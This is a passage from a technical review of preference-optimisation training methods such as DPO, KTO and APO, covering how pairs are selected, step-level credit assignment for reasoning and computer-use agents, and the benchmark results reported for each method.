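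Training on fewer pairs was less reliable for reasoning. Qi and colleagues also trained explicit reward models on the same subsets and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known winners. On its reasoning questions, models trained on the selected tenth did worse than those trained on the full dataset in all four cases. With Skywork, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

Djuhera and colleagues made a less drastic cut and tested it on a wider range of skills. They used language models to label every pair in five datasets by task, difficulty and prompt quality, and an independent reward model to check how the answers were ranked. In four of the datasets, including TuluDPO and UltraFeedback, the reward model's ranking matched the dataset's for only 70–80% of the pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, but many of the pairs were ranked wrongly or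 had answers of very similar quality.

The first mixture kept about 170,000 pairs with good prompts, highly rated chosen answers and labels that matched the reward model's scores. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 54.16% across 14 benchmarks, barely ahead of TuluDPO's 53.96%, and was worse at coding and following precise instructions because the filter had removed too many useful examples of those tasks. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code raised the average to 55.36%, and another 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.04%. The final set of 190,000 pairs, called UltraMix, beat TuluDPO on all eight models trained. UltraMix draws on five datasets, so its success shows the value of a better mixture and doesn't mean that 70% of TuluDPO would have been enough.

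### Close pairs or clear ones

Qi and colleagues recommend the pairs that a model is least able to tell apart. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The model did better when the difference was larger.

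The two studies measure difficulty differently. One uses the gap in ratings, which shows how much better one answer is, and the other uses the gap in implicit rewards, which shows how strongly a particular model has learned to favour the chosen answer. A pair with a wide gap in ratings can still have a small or negative gap in implicit rewards if the model hasn't learned to favour the better answer.

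The selection rule used by Qi and colleagues picks pairs that the scoring model ranks wrongly, as well as close calls. It starts from the most negative gap, so if the model disagrees with the label on more than a tenth of the pairs, it disagrees on every selected pair. This is likely, since the implicit reward models tested by Razin and colleagues ranked about a third of new UltraFeedback pairs wrongly. However, the mathematical argument for the rule covers only gaps of zero or more.

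The results are compatible if the most useful pairs have a clear winner that the policy doesn't yet prefer. A pair of nearly equal answers gives the policy little to learn and is more likely to be mislabelled, while a clear pair that the policy already ranks correctly produces only a small gradient. Neither study tests this combination directly.

Close pairs can still be useful for imitation, because both answers may be good. Pang and colleagues' MixDPO trains with DPO on the clear pairs first, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the main win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is also sensitive to how many pairs are moved to the fine-tuning stage. With about 18,700 pairs, the AlpacaEval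 2 score was 6.5%, and with about 30,700 it was 3.8%, both below ordinary DPO.

### Making pairs from the policy's own answers

Developers can also make new pairs by having a reward model pick the best and worst of the policy's own answers, as Swamy and colleagues did for online DPO. Even a small share of this on-policy data can help. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10%, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones.

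Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that sampling more answers often doesn't improve the pairs, even though the best of 200 is usually better than the best of five. They sampled between five and 200 answers per prompt from four models. When they paired the best answer with the worst, results stayed flat or fell as the number of answers grew.

To find out why, they took 200 answers to each prompt and varied which ones went into the pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the highest-scoring answer was always the chosen one. "SD" is the standard deviation of the reward scores for each prompt's answers.

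| Rejected answer | Llama base | Llama Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 SD below the mean | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD above the mean | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

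Rejecting an answer about two standard deviations below the mean worked better than rejecting the worst answer on all four models, although on three of them the exact choice between that point and the mean made little difference. Rejecting an answer almost as good as the chosen one worked much worse, which is more evidence against close pairs.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five answers is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below. An answer that bad is easy to tell apart from the best one, and the policy rarely produces it. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best answer with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, and they suspect overfitting. The policy may be learning to avoid rare failures instead of its common mistakes.

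Their remedy is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. Results on all four models then improved as the number of samples grew, apart from a slight drop for Llama Instruct between 100 and 200. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama Instruct reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the best sample was paired with the worst overall. But earlier researchers had reported 48.2% with DPO and five samples, so generating 80 times as many answers added only 0.9 percentage points.

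### What selection saves

Selecting pairs after labelling reduces the compute needed for training, but not the number of labels. Qi and colleagues' method needs both answers and a label for every pair before it can discard 90% of the pairs. It also needs a scoring model that has already had preference training.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this work by selecting prompts before the policy answers them. Its method, DOTA, groups similar prompts and generates pairs for a few from each group. It then draws more prompts from the groups where the policy tends to give the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one, but occasionally samples the others too. DOTA cut total computation to about a third with little or no loss of accuracy. A reward model still labels the new pairs, so the method still needs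 the human comparisons used to train that model.

When labels are the main expense, another option is to put more effort into each pair. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied explicit reward models trained on pairs whose chosen answer is the best of N samples. A larger N makes the chosen answers better and the differences clearer, but leaves fewer comparisons between ordinary answers. The chosen answer is below the median in a quarter of pairs when N is 2, but in only about one in 65,000 when N is 16. They therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are cheap.

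In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N at 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N at 2. The smaller dataset has a quarter as many pairs but requires twice as many generated answers, and it may not save any human effort. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, or 30,720 for the smaller dataset. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of N answers takes at most about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. People would save time only if they could pick the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible with images but is much harder with long answers.

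The claim that DPO needs a lot of data is weakest for general chat, where training on 6,000 to 10,000 pairs from a larger machine-labelled set can work as well as training on the whole set. The claim is stronger for models that also need to reason, write code and follow precise instructions, since the best open mixtures for those still have around 200,000 pairs. These experiments don't show that a developer using human labels could collect only a tenth as many from the start, but the results with random samples suggest that it is worth trying for chat.

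## Pairing failed attempts with successful ones

DPO can learn from a failed attempt only if there is a better attempt at the same task to pair it with. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and a verifier marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The model fails every time on 40 tasks, succeeds twice on each of another 40, and succeeds every time on the remaining 20.

| Tasks | Successes per task | Failures | Failures used by one pair per task | Failures used by all possible pairs |
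|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 of 8 | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 of 8 | 240 | 40 | 240 |
| 20 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | – | 560 | 40 | 240 |

Making one pair for each task with mixed results uses only 7% of the failures. Each of these tasks has two successes and six failures, which allow 12 different pairs. Making all 12 for each task gives 480 pairs and uses 240 failures, but the pairs overlap heavily because each success appears in six of them. Neither rule can use the other 320 failures, 57% of the total, because they come from the hardest tasks, which the model never solved.

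More attempts would turn up some successes. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all of eight attempts, but only a 19% chance of failing all of 32. Tasks far beyond the model's ability would still produce no pairs.

### Borrowing successes from an expert

The successful attempt can also come from an expert, as in exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which Song, Yin and colleagues introduced in *Trial and Error* (2024). They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert trajectories, then had the agent try each training task once. If its reward differed from the expert's, the two trajectories became a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen trajectory. After DPO on these pairs, the agent tried the tasks again, and its new failures supplied pairs for the next round. With an expert trajectory for every task, all 560 failures in the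 example could go into pairs.

They tested ETO in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and buys a product that matches a description. In ScienceWorld it does elementary science experiments, and in ALFWorld it does household chores, both in text. The expert trajectories came from people, GPT-4 and search programs. The table shows average rewards out of 100. "New" means variations that the training tasks didn't include, such as boiling lead instead of water.

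| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld (new) | ALFWorld | ALFWorld (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO did best in every column. Rejection sampling used the same expert trajectories plus the agent's own successes, so its smaller gains suggest that the agent learned from its failures under ETO. Some of ETO's gain came from partial credit, though. On the new ScienceWorld tasks, the average reward rose by 12 points, but the success rate rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%.

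Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld improved for the first two rounds of the cycle and later declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than it had been before ETO. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and the same expert trajectories.

They also tried ETO on WebShop with no expert data, by pairing the untuned model's better attempts with its worse ones. The average reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Rejection sampling alone raised it from 17.9 to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2. At least in this test, the pairs helped only after the model had learned to imitate its own successes.

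### Sound steps in failures, bad steps in successes

Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO assumes the agent goes wrong from its first action. Many failed attempts start well, and DPO on whole trajectories penalises the good early steps along with the mistake. It also reinforces any bad steps in a successful attempt. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment.

Bad steps in successful attempts are easy to miss. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The model's solution reaches the correct answer, that she still needs $5, but it includes a step giving the total she needs as 100 × 2 = $200, which plays no part in the answer. A verifier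 that checks only the final answer passes this solution, and training on it makes the pointless step more likely.

Setlur and colleagues tested how much harm misleading steps do by inserting them into correct solutions and fine-tuning a model on the result. Every training solution still ended with the right answer, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the one that had generated the solutions, and it wrote more misleading steps.

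Adding more pairs can offset the damage to sound steps if those steps also appear in chosen attempts. This is less likely in ETO, because the expert writes most of the chosen trajectories and the agent writes most of the rejected ones. So the agent's own way of carrying out a sound step appears mainly in rejected trajectories.

Long trajectories can also dilute the useful part of a pair, even when both attempts succeed. In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) paired two successful ways of doing the same phone task, one more careful with the user's privacy than the other. Only a few steps in each pair involved privacy. Ordinary DPO scored 31.9 for compliance with the user's privacy preference. Giving more weight to the steps that mattered raised the score to 38.9, and it rose to 46.2 when training also ignored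 the blank steps added to make the two trajectories equally long.

### Finding the first bad step

Setlur and colleagues studied a method called per-step DPO, which Hwang and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. It estimates how promising a solution is after each step by having the model finish it several times from that point. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer estimates the step's value:

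value(step) = the probability of a correct final answer if the model continues from this step.

The step's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

advantage(step) = value(step) − value(previous step).

Suppose a model has written a failed solution, and it generates ten continuations from the start and from each of the first four steps.

| Point in the solution | Successful continuations | Value | Advantage |
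|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | – |
| Step 1 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Step 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Step 4 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The solution goes wrong at step 3. Step 4 may be a valid deduction from a false result, and its advantage is zero because it made the solution no worse. The method finds the mistake without anyone reading the solution. It needs only a known final answer and enough computation to generate the continuations.

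Per-step DPO then cuts off the failed solution after the first step with the lowest value, which is step 3 here, and uses the shortened solution as the rejected answer. The chosen answer is a complete correct solution to the same problem. Training therefore does not penalise later steps for an earlier mistake. Steps 1 and 2 are still part of the rejected answer, so training can make them less likely too, unless the chosen solution begins the same way.

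In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a cruder estimate than the table suggests. They generated five continuations from each step and checked whether at least one was correct. If a single continuation succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^5.

A step with p at 0.3 passes the check 83% of the time, so the method mainly picks out steps that leave the model with little chance of recovery. It can still flag the wrong step, because such a step fails the other 17% of the time, and a long solution has more steps where this can happen.

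### Why this resembles reinforcement learning

An established method called advantage-weighted reinforcement learning trains a policy to imitate its own sampled steps, but gives each step a weight of exp(advantage / β). Its best policy is

best(step) ∝ ref(step) × exp(advantage / β),

where both probabilities depend on the steps so far. This is the formula for the best policy in RLHF, applied to one step at a time, with the advantage as the reward.

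Suppose that, partway through a solution, a model is equally likely to write a sound step, which leads to success 90% of the time, or a flawed one, which leads to success 10% of the time. The value before the step is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4. With β at 0.3, which Setlur and colleagues used for one of their datasets, the weights are 3.79 and 0.26. The sound step's probability rises from 50% to about 94%, and the overall chance of success from 50% to about 85%. Training has the most effect where the choice of step matters most to success. If both steps had led to success equally often, their advantages would have been zero and neither probability would have changed.

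Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO has the same best policy as this method if its pairs meet three conditions. The two answers in a pair must share their opening steps and differ only in the next one. The reference model must have generated both the opening and the two candidate steps. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, with advantages as the rewards. DPO then performs credit assignment without advantages in its loss, because the labels already reflect them.

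The pairs in most of their experiments don't meet these conditions. The chosen answer is a complete solution that may take a different route from the first line, and the method searches for the lowest value instead of comparing advantages. The theorem gives good reason to expect step-level pairs to help, but it doesn't cover the version that produced their main results.

### Eight times the synthetic data

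The main experiments used two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the same style, with solutions. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on different amounts of this data, then compared several ways of improving the fine-tuned models without adding new problems.

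Rejection sampling worked about as well as fine-tuning on twice as many synthetic problems. For each problem, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions, and up to four different correct ones went into the training data. Adding more correct solutions for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it made results worse. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to bad steps that the answer check couldn't detect.

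Ordinary DPO, which paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, didn't improve on the fine-tuned model. Adjusting β didn't fully prevent DPO from making results worse. Pairing solutions whose wording differed most helped somewhat. Per-step DPO did much better, matching the result of fine-tuning on about eight times as many synthetic problems.

The improvement in accuracy is smaller than the eightfold figure suggests. In the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted, the error rate after fine-tuning is proportional to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic problems. Eight times as many problems therefore cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. A model that got half of the MATH problems wrong would then get about 45% wrong.

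The figure is also a count of synthetic problems, not human labels. Language models wrote the problems and reference solutions, and a program marked each attempt by comparing its final answer with the reference. Nobody compared pairs of solutions by hand, so the result doesn't show that step-level pairs would reduce the number of human preference labels needed by a factor of eight.

Setlur and colleagues also tried a fuller version of the method, which cuts off a correct solution at its first low-value step and uses the truncated solution as another rejected answer. On MATH, this lowered the error rate further for every dataset size they tested.

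Ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions can improve accuracy. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice logic questions. Ordinary pairs raised its accuracy on the LogiQA-v2 test from 45.5% to 53.1%. Adding pairs in which both solutions were correct but one had better steps raised accuracy to 55.5%. On ReClor, a second logic test, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 60.4% and then to 61.7%. Ordinary pairs accounted for most of the gain on both tests, so Setlur and colleagues' result may depend on the type of problem or the training settings.

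### The cost of sampling, and when it misleads

Setlur and colleagues generated five continuations from every step of eight failed solutions to each problem. If each solution has six steps, that makes 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 continuations per problem, or about 3.8 million for 16,000 problems. Reproducing all of their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs. Jiao and colleagues reduced the computation by generating continuations for only some of the solutions. They used the results to train a process reward model, which scores individual steps, and then used the model to score the remaining solutions.

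The estimates can mislead if the model usually reaches the right answer despite a bad step. The step then appears valuable, so each round of training makes it more common, which can raise its estimated value further.

Memorisation causes a similar problem, as Setlur and colleagues found on a toy task. They gave a small GPT-2 model a list of links that formed two paths from a central point, and asked it for the path to a particular end. Only the first turn is difficult, since the model can copy the rest from the list. During ordinary fine-tuning, the model tended to memorise the first turn for each training example, which didn't help it with new ones. Per-step DPO fixed this when applied to a lightly fine-tuned model, but made no difference to a heavily fine-tuned one, because nearly every continuation on the memorised examples succeeded and so no step looked worse than any other.

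### Checking that another action would have worked

Sampling takes far more resources for agents than for mathematics, because every continuation has to run in the environment, with real searches, files or web pages. Judging each action from a single run would reduce this, but it worked poorly when Song and colleagues tried it on WebShop. They followed the expert's trajectory up to a certain step, let the agent finish the task from there, and used the final reward to decide whether the agent's action at that step was better or worse than the expert's. With the same training settings as ETO, the average reward fell from 63.1 before this training to 8.3. With gentler settings, it was 62.8, still slightly below the starting score.

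They suspect that the labels were inaccurate. If a run fails because of a mistake at step 7, this method labels a sound choice at step 3 as bad.

In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced a more careful approach, Critical Step Optimisation (CSO). It starts with a failed run by the policy. At each step, a stronger model suggests five other actions, and a process reward model scores these and the original action from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both models. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.

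CSO then tests the high-scoring alternatives at each candidate step. It returns to that step in the run, substitutes the new action, and lets the policy continue alone until the task ends. If the policy succeeds, the new action becomes the chosen answer and the original action becomes the rejected one, both following the same history. The stronger model supplies only one action, so a success also shows that the policy can complete the rest of the task.

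Li and colleagues tested CSO on CK-Pro-8B, a research agent that searches the web and uses other tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 103 text questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch.

| Method | What it trains on | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| Rejection sampling | The policy's own successes | 34.9 | 20.0 |
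| ETO | Whole expert successes and policy failures | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-DPO | Pairs at every step, chosen by step scores | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | Steps from successful and failed runs | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | Verified alternatives at critical steps | 49.5 | 29.0 |

CSO also did slightly better than GPT-4.1, which scored 45.6 and 27.0. But the tests are small. CSO's lead over IPR on GAIA is about five questions, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain, even though Li and colleagues averaged three runs.

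The comparison between different versions of CSO is more informative about the value of checking.

| How CSO selected its pairs | Pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Step scores and verification | 671 | 49.5 |
| Verification only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Step scores only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

The policy improved more from training on the 671 verified pairs than on six times as many unverified ones. Verification without step scores worked almost as well but needed nearly three times as many pairs, so the scores mainly reduced the amount of data required. The quality of the scores still mattered, since accuracy on GAIA's easiest questions was 61.5% with Claude as the process reward model but 53.3% with GPT-4.1.

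CSO's verification can wrongly mark a step as critical because it doesn't retry the original action, which might succeed on a second try since the policy's later actions are partly random. Suppose the policy has a 20% chance of finishing the task from a given step, whichever action it takes. If CSO tests five alternatives once each, at least one will succeed 67% of the time, and the step will look critical when it isn't. CSO also requires the original action to have a low score, which should remove many of these cases. Per-step DPO instead runs several continuations after the original step.

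Li and colleagues estimate that building the pairs took about 168 million tokens per round for CSO, which is 19% more than the 141 million for Step-DPO but less than the 212 million for ETO. These figures count all tokens equally, although a token from a commercial model can cost far more than one from an 8-billion-parameter model. CSO also needs tasks with answers that a verifier can check, and an environment that can return to an earlier point in a run.

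Over repeated rounds, ETO at first improved on GAIA's easiest questions, but by the third round it scored below the starting model, much as it had on ALFWorld. CSO reached its best score in the second round and kept it in the third. Li and colleagues think ETO made the policy unlearn correct behaviour by penalising every step in a failed run. Song and colleagues' explanation, overfitting to a fixed set of expert trajectories, could also be right. Neither group tested the two explanations against each other.

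### Agents that use phones and computers

Agents that operate phones and computers look at screenshots and respond with actions such as clicks, swipes and typing. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes earlier systems that trained with DPO on pairs of successful and failed runs. One of them, Agent Q, found its successful runs by searching many possible sequences of actions. More recent systems look for the point where the successful and failed runs diverge.

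In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare a failed run with a successful run of the same or an equivalent task. They look for the first step where the agent was in effectively the same situation in both runs but took a different action. The chosen answer at that step is the successful run's action, or a newly written one if the runs don't line up well enough.

They also make a second pair for the step just after the mistake. The rejected answer is the agent's actual response, which carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The chosen answer is a newly written response in which the agent notices the unexpected screen and plans a way to recover. The first pair trains the agent to avoid the mistake, and the second trains it to recover after making one.

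EvoCUA-32B completed 56.7% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer use, about 15 percentage points more than the model it started from. That gain comes from the whole training process, which also included fine-tuning and rejection sampling on tens of thousands of successful runs, so it doesn't measure the effect of the pairs alone.

Comparing two recorded runs takes much less compute than sampling new continuations from every step, but the first difference between them isn't always a mistake. An agent might fill in a form in a different order and go wrong much later. *UI-Voyager* (2026) also matches screens between successful and failed runs. It keeps the matches in order, so once a step in the failed run matches a step in the successful run, later failed steps can match only that step or ones after it. Matching several failed steps to the same successful one is useful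 if the agent keeps returning to a screen and repeating the same error.

Kim, Kim and Hwang (*Learn from Weaknesses*, 2026) measured the effect of the training method more directly. Their method, LearnWeak, used EvoCUA-32B as a teacher for two smaller agents, EvoCUA-8B and OpenCUA-7B. They collected tasks that the teacher completed and the student failed, then replayed the teacher's run and had the student propose an action at each step. If the student's action differed from the teacher's, the teacher's response became the chosen answer and the student's became the rejected one.

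LearnWeak also restricts which words in a response affect the loss. Each response contains reasoning, a description of the intended action, and a command that carries it out. If the student chose the wrong kind of action, such as clicking instead of typing, the loss covers the description and the command. If it chose the right kind of action but got the details wrong, such as the position of a click, the loss covers only the command. The loss never covers the reasoning, so the student can keep its own reasoning style.

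The table shows average success rates for EvoCUA-8B on four OSWorld applications. All the training methods used the same data.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 40.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses | 45.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on selected parts of the response | 48.9% |
| DPO on selected parts of the response | 55.2% |

Ordinary DPO did no better than imitating the teacher, even though its pairs already compared single steps. Most of LearnWeak's gain came from narrowing the comparison within each step. LearnWeak achieved this gain even though some of its rejected actions may have been good, since it doesn't check whether the student's action would also have worked.

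Across eight applications, the full method raised EvoCUA-8B's success rate from 50.7% to 62.2% and OpenCUA-7B's from 37.7% to 48.7%. EvoCUA-8B came close to its teacher's average of 63.8% and beat it in three applications. These are good results for small models, but Kimi K2.6, a much stronger general model, scored 79.5% without this training. LearnWeak also trains a separate add-on for each application and needs a teacher that can already do the tasks.

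The failures were most useful when they came from the agent being trained. Averaged over the same four applications, OpenCUA-7B scored 31.9% before training, 41.4% after training on data built from its own failures, and only 33.3% after training on data built from EvoCUA-8B's failures. Li and colleagues found something similar with CSO. Pairing the stronger model's successes with the policy's failures gave 49.5% on GAIA, compared with 46.6% when the failures also came from the stronger model.

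Step-level pairs can also take account of the reasoning before an action. CoME, a phone agent, summarises the screen, plans the next part of the task and decides on an action before it writes the command. In *CoME*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure how much each stage helps to predict the correct command. If a screen summary raises the correct command's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain is log(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92. If the plan then lowers it to 0.25, the gain is about −0.69. A response can be the chosen answer only if it reaches the correct action and every stage has a positive gain, which rules out answers that are right by luck after a misleading plan. CoME matched the correct action 67.0% of the time on AITZ, a set of recorded phone tasks, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier agent. CoME also has a new architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed to the pairs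 alone.

All these methods look for particular steps to correct, but some failures have no clear turning point. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that many failed runs contain long stretches in which the agent keeps acting without making progress, often repeating the same clicks. Other runs look sensible at every step but drift away from the task, and the agent eventually declares that it has finished. Correcting the first bad click may not teach an agent to get out of a loop. EvoCUA's recovery pairs and UI-Voyager's repeated matches are better suited to that problem. A run that drifts is harder to correct by matching screens, because it may eventually stop sharing screens with a successful one.

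## Learning from failures that have no successful partner

Every method in the previous section needs a successful answer from some source, but other methods can train on a failure that has no successful partner. KTO labels each stored answer individually. Reinforcement learning with a verifier gives failures a negative weight, though its most common version doesn't work on tasks that the model never solves.

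### One label per answer

Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers labelled "desirable" or "undesirable", so a user's thumbs-down or a verifier's fail mark can serve directly as a label. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

KTO takes an answer's log ratio, log(π(y) / ref(y)), and compares it with a baseline z. The loss is

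λ_D × [1 − σ(β(log ratio − z))] for a desirable answer, and

λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − log ratio))] for an undesirable one.

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of answer counts. The baseline z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log ratio over the policy's own answers.

This baseline stands in for the missing partner. In DPO, the second answer cancels the β log Z(x) term in the reward. The policy's average reward on the prompt equals βz plus the same term, so subtracting that average cancels it too:

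β(log ratio − z) = reward − average reward.

In the earlier example with three answers, the best policy gives answer C a log ratio of 0.973, and the policy's KL divergence is 0.323. The difference is 0.65, which is also C's reward of 2 minus the average reward of 1.35.

In practice the cancellation is only approximate. Calculating z exactly would require many new answers to every prompt, so KTO estimates it from the training batch. It matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. The whole batch shares one estimate, so the estimate can't adjust for how hard each prompt is.

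Suppose β is 0.1, z is 1 and both weights are 1. A failed answer has a log ratio of 4, so the policy is about 55 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. Its loss is 1 − σ(−0.3), or about 0.57. If training lowers the log ratio to −4, the loss falls to 1 − σ(0.5), or about 0.38, without any successful answer to compare it with.

The curve flattens at both ends, so KTO pushes hardest on answers near the baseline. If the failed answer's log ratio were 50 above the baseline, the push would be less than 3% of its maximum. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs it ranks most wrongly, and its gradient weight for a pair ranked wrongly by the same amount would be 0.99 out of a possible 1. KTO's weaker push helps when the label is wrong, since an answer that the policy strongly favours may well be good, but it hurts when the answer is an ingrained mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge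 that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary.

The weights matter when failures greatly outnumber successes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of desirable answers be 1 to 1.5 times as large as λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With ten failures for every success and λ_U set to 1, λ_D would be between 10 and 15. They suggest favouring the undesirable answers only for tasks where avoiding bad answers matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

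### How KTO compared with DPO

In their main experiments, from 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues took ordinary preference data and labelled every chosen answer desirable and every rejected answer undesirable. They then trained Pythia and Llama models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Even a simplified PPO that ran on stored answers, with rewards of +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model except the largest.

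The KTO paper tested whether KTO was benefiting from the pairs in its training data. It discarded more and more of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B, and kept all the undesirable ones. With 90% of the desirable answers gone, most of the undesirable ones had no partner. KTO with λ_D set to 13.33 still beat DPO trained on the full dataset.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also describes training Mistral-7B with KTO on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, using only one answer per prompt. This cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the answers meant for fine-tuning. KTO won 63.1% of the time, and DPO, trained on all the pairs, won 60.0%. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly 4 points either way, so the result is better evidence that KTO performed about as well as DPO than that it performed better.

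KTO's biggest lead over DPO seems to have come mostly from the curve in its loss function, which flattens at the ends, and had little to do with unpaired labels. Both methods started from the fine-tuned version of Zephyr and trained on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, DPO scored 40.0% and KTO scored 53.5%. KTO still scored 50.0% when it trained on only one answer from each pair, but its score fell to 42.5% when Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced its curve with the log σ curve that DPO uses.

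An undesirable answer in these tests was also only the loser of a comparison, and many losing answers are passable. The experiments show that training can work without paired answers, but they provide less evidence about how much a model can learn from an attempt that actually failed.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is naturally binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. If the data are already preference pairs, with little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to work better because KTO may underfit. A lower β and longer training reduce that risk. They think KTO did well in their tests because most public preference datasets are noisy.

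### Later comparisons

A label such as "desirable" also depends on which model is being trained. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10. If the chosen answers in its training data deserve 8 and the rejected ones 6, making the chosen answers more likely could make the model worse. This could happen in practice, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback.

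Anchored Preference Optimisation (APO) specifies the direction in which each answer's probability should move. APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Apart from a constant, its loss is the sum of KTO's losses for the two answers, with the baseline at zero and equal weights. APO-down is for models that are already better than their data, and lowers the probability of both answers, but that of the rejected one more.

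D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, using DPO, KTO, supervised fine-tuning and both forms of APO. APO did best on every dataset. The best run improved the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65%. Its pairs came from GPT-4-turbo making small corrections to the model's own answers, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute most of the gain to those close contrasts. But every dataset had complete pairs, so the comparison didn't test KTO on the unpaired data it was designed for.

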